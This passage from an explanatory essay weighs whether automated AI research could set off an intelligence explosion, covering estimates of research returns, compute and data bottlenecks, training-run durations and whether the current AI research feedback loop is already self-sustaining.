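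It isn't clear what "better software" should mean. The estimates are based on how efficiently models can be trained, but the number of artificial researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use a trained model. Intelligence may also matter more than numbers. Chan and colleagues point out that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case the true *r* would be higher.

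Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). This makes an intelligence explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but does not rule one out. Estimates of *r* already account for this growing difficulty. An explosion depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the automated workforce.

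### Compute and data

As AI software improved, companies added both chips and researchers. An automated workforce would add only labour, at least until new data centres opened, so past progress may be a misleading guide to what labour can do alone.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula, a common economic assumption in which labour can always partly replace compute, holding the number of chips fixed cuts the effective *r* to a third of the original figure. The estimates then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the loop fades.

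The 1.5-year calculation and this objection to it rest on the same estimates. Chan and colleagues say that their calculation ignores compute bottlenecks and that the evidence on these is mixed. Correcting for them, with the other figures unchanged, would make φ about −0.54, and the pace would halve within about a year instead of rising tenfold in a year and a half.

Progress could still be very fast for a while. Under the same assumption, a thousand times as much labour would raise research effort tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The laboratory would speed up sharply when it automated research, then gradually slow down.

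How well labour can replace compute is itself uncertain. Economists often describe research effort with a formula such as

(½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is negative, there is a limit to what labour can achieve. At ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with *s* = ½, and unlimited labour only doubles the pace. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is about 30-fold, according to Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. A small change in a number that nobody has measured well therefore separates a doubling from a 30-fold acceleration, at which a year's software progress would take 12 days.

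*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, they could replace each other. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they could not.

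More efficient software does not remove the second kind of bottleneck. Suppose an improvement halves the cost of every training run. The laboratory can then afford twice as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a leading model twice as large in effective terms. If an experiment is informative only when it is at least, say, a tenth the size of the leading model, the laboratory can afford no more informative experiments than before.

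The main uncertainty is whether experiments have to get larger. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. But some improvements matter only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms had made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If this pattern continued with a fixed number of chips, AI researchers might invent good methods that nobody had enough compute to use.

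The pattern may also have a less discouraging explanation. Companies have been building larger models every year, so they have looked for methods that suit them. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small models.

Ho and Whitfill suggest that a company could help settle this by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of compute and counting the improvements each team finds. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports, but managers already choose between researchers and compute whenever they set a budget.

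Data may be another limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit in mathematics and coding, and could often do so in AI research, where an agent can change some code, train a small model and read the score. It helps less in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower.

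### Resistant tasks and long training runs

Amdahl's law sets a permanent limit only if some tasks always need people. In a theoretical study cited by Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three economists found that automation could lead to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. This shows that explosive growth is possible in principle, but the study provides no evidence about which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or for how long.

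People have often guessed wrong about which research tasks would be hard to automate. Designing algorithms seemed fairly safe until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026). The same article suggests that it may be some time before an AI system can negotiate to buy a collection of undigitized scientific papers.

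Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million in compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. A second tenfold gain in the same process lowers the total only to $50.5 million. Progress looks explosive at first, then almost stops until AI can improve the other process too.

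The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it became good at mathematics. According to Smith's post, he argues that both fields reward persistence in collecting easy improvements. In METR's NanoGPT test, however, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare such agents to people who pick the low apples and cannot reach the higher ones. More copies of the same model would not find the harder improvements, but later models may.

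Training runs are another bottleneck, because they take time even when AI does all the work. The longest now take three months or more. A laboratory can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs and experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that such workarounds exist but find no direct evidence of how much they can help.

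In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time each generation of AI takes to build the next a neglected part of the problem. He finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose every generation takes at least three months, and successive generations are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as the one before. Growth keeps accelerating, but there are never more than four generations in a year. This minimum time rules out the series in the first section, in which the intervals halve and endless generations fit into two years.

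### Is the loop already strong enough?

The *r* in Chan and colleagues' calculation describes a fully automated laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the acceleration is already self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. They call it self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

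In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each round produces a larger proportional gain than the last.

The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate from past models that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling research effort triples efficiency (*r* = 1). The loop then keeps going only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

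No one has measured that gain directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of 4. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), so the loop would be about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be. To reach the threshold, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be around 10.

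The paper treats the 9% as generous, because self-reported uplift is probably too high and applies to only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a newer estimate by Anson Ho in which algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. However, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than in the model, each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher. It is reasonable to conclude that the threshold has not yet been reached, but one revised estimate could reverse that conclusion.

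Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but, citing Cunningham and colleagues, add that gains from newer systems "are likely approaching" it. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so it does not show how much the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. "Likely approaching" is a fair description of that trend, but the calculation does not show when gains will cross the threshold. Crossing it would not guarantee an explosion, since Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for one, and the loop could weaken again.

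The loop can also still be too weak even if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues assume that, at full automation, software that is twice as good doubles the effective research workforce. According to the rough calculation, the same improvement now adds only about 50% to research effort. Full automation would close that gap, provided that compute did not hold the research back.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which is much further away than Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest at face value. Most of this difference could come from the estimate of uplift. If AI had made Anthropic's research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times, Cunningham and colleagues' method would also give a shortfall of about five to ten times. (This is not how Naam reached his figure, but it shows what would have to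 be true for the two to agree.)

METR's later report on Anthropic gives some support to each side. Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, and METR has since found an acceleration at one company. But if AI made that company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and progress rises in proportion to research effort, the gain averages only about 3% per point over 16 points, a fifth of the threshold. Most of the speed-up came after October 2025, so the figure for the newest models may be well above that average. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

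Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in skills with a clear score, such as optimizing programs, than in the broader abilities that most jobs require. AI might then improve its own training methods quickly while becoming useful to a hospital or a construction company much more slowly. Such a loop could also depend on new data centres, and local opposition in the United States helped to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
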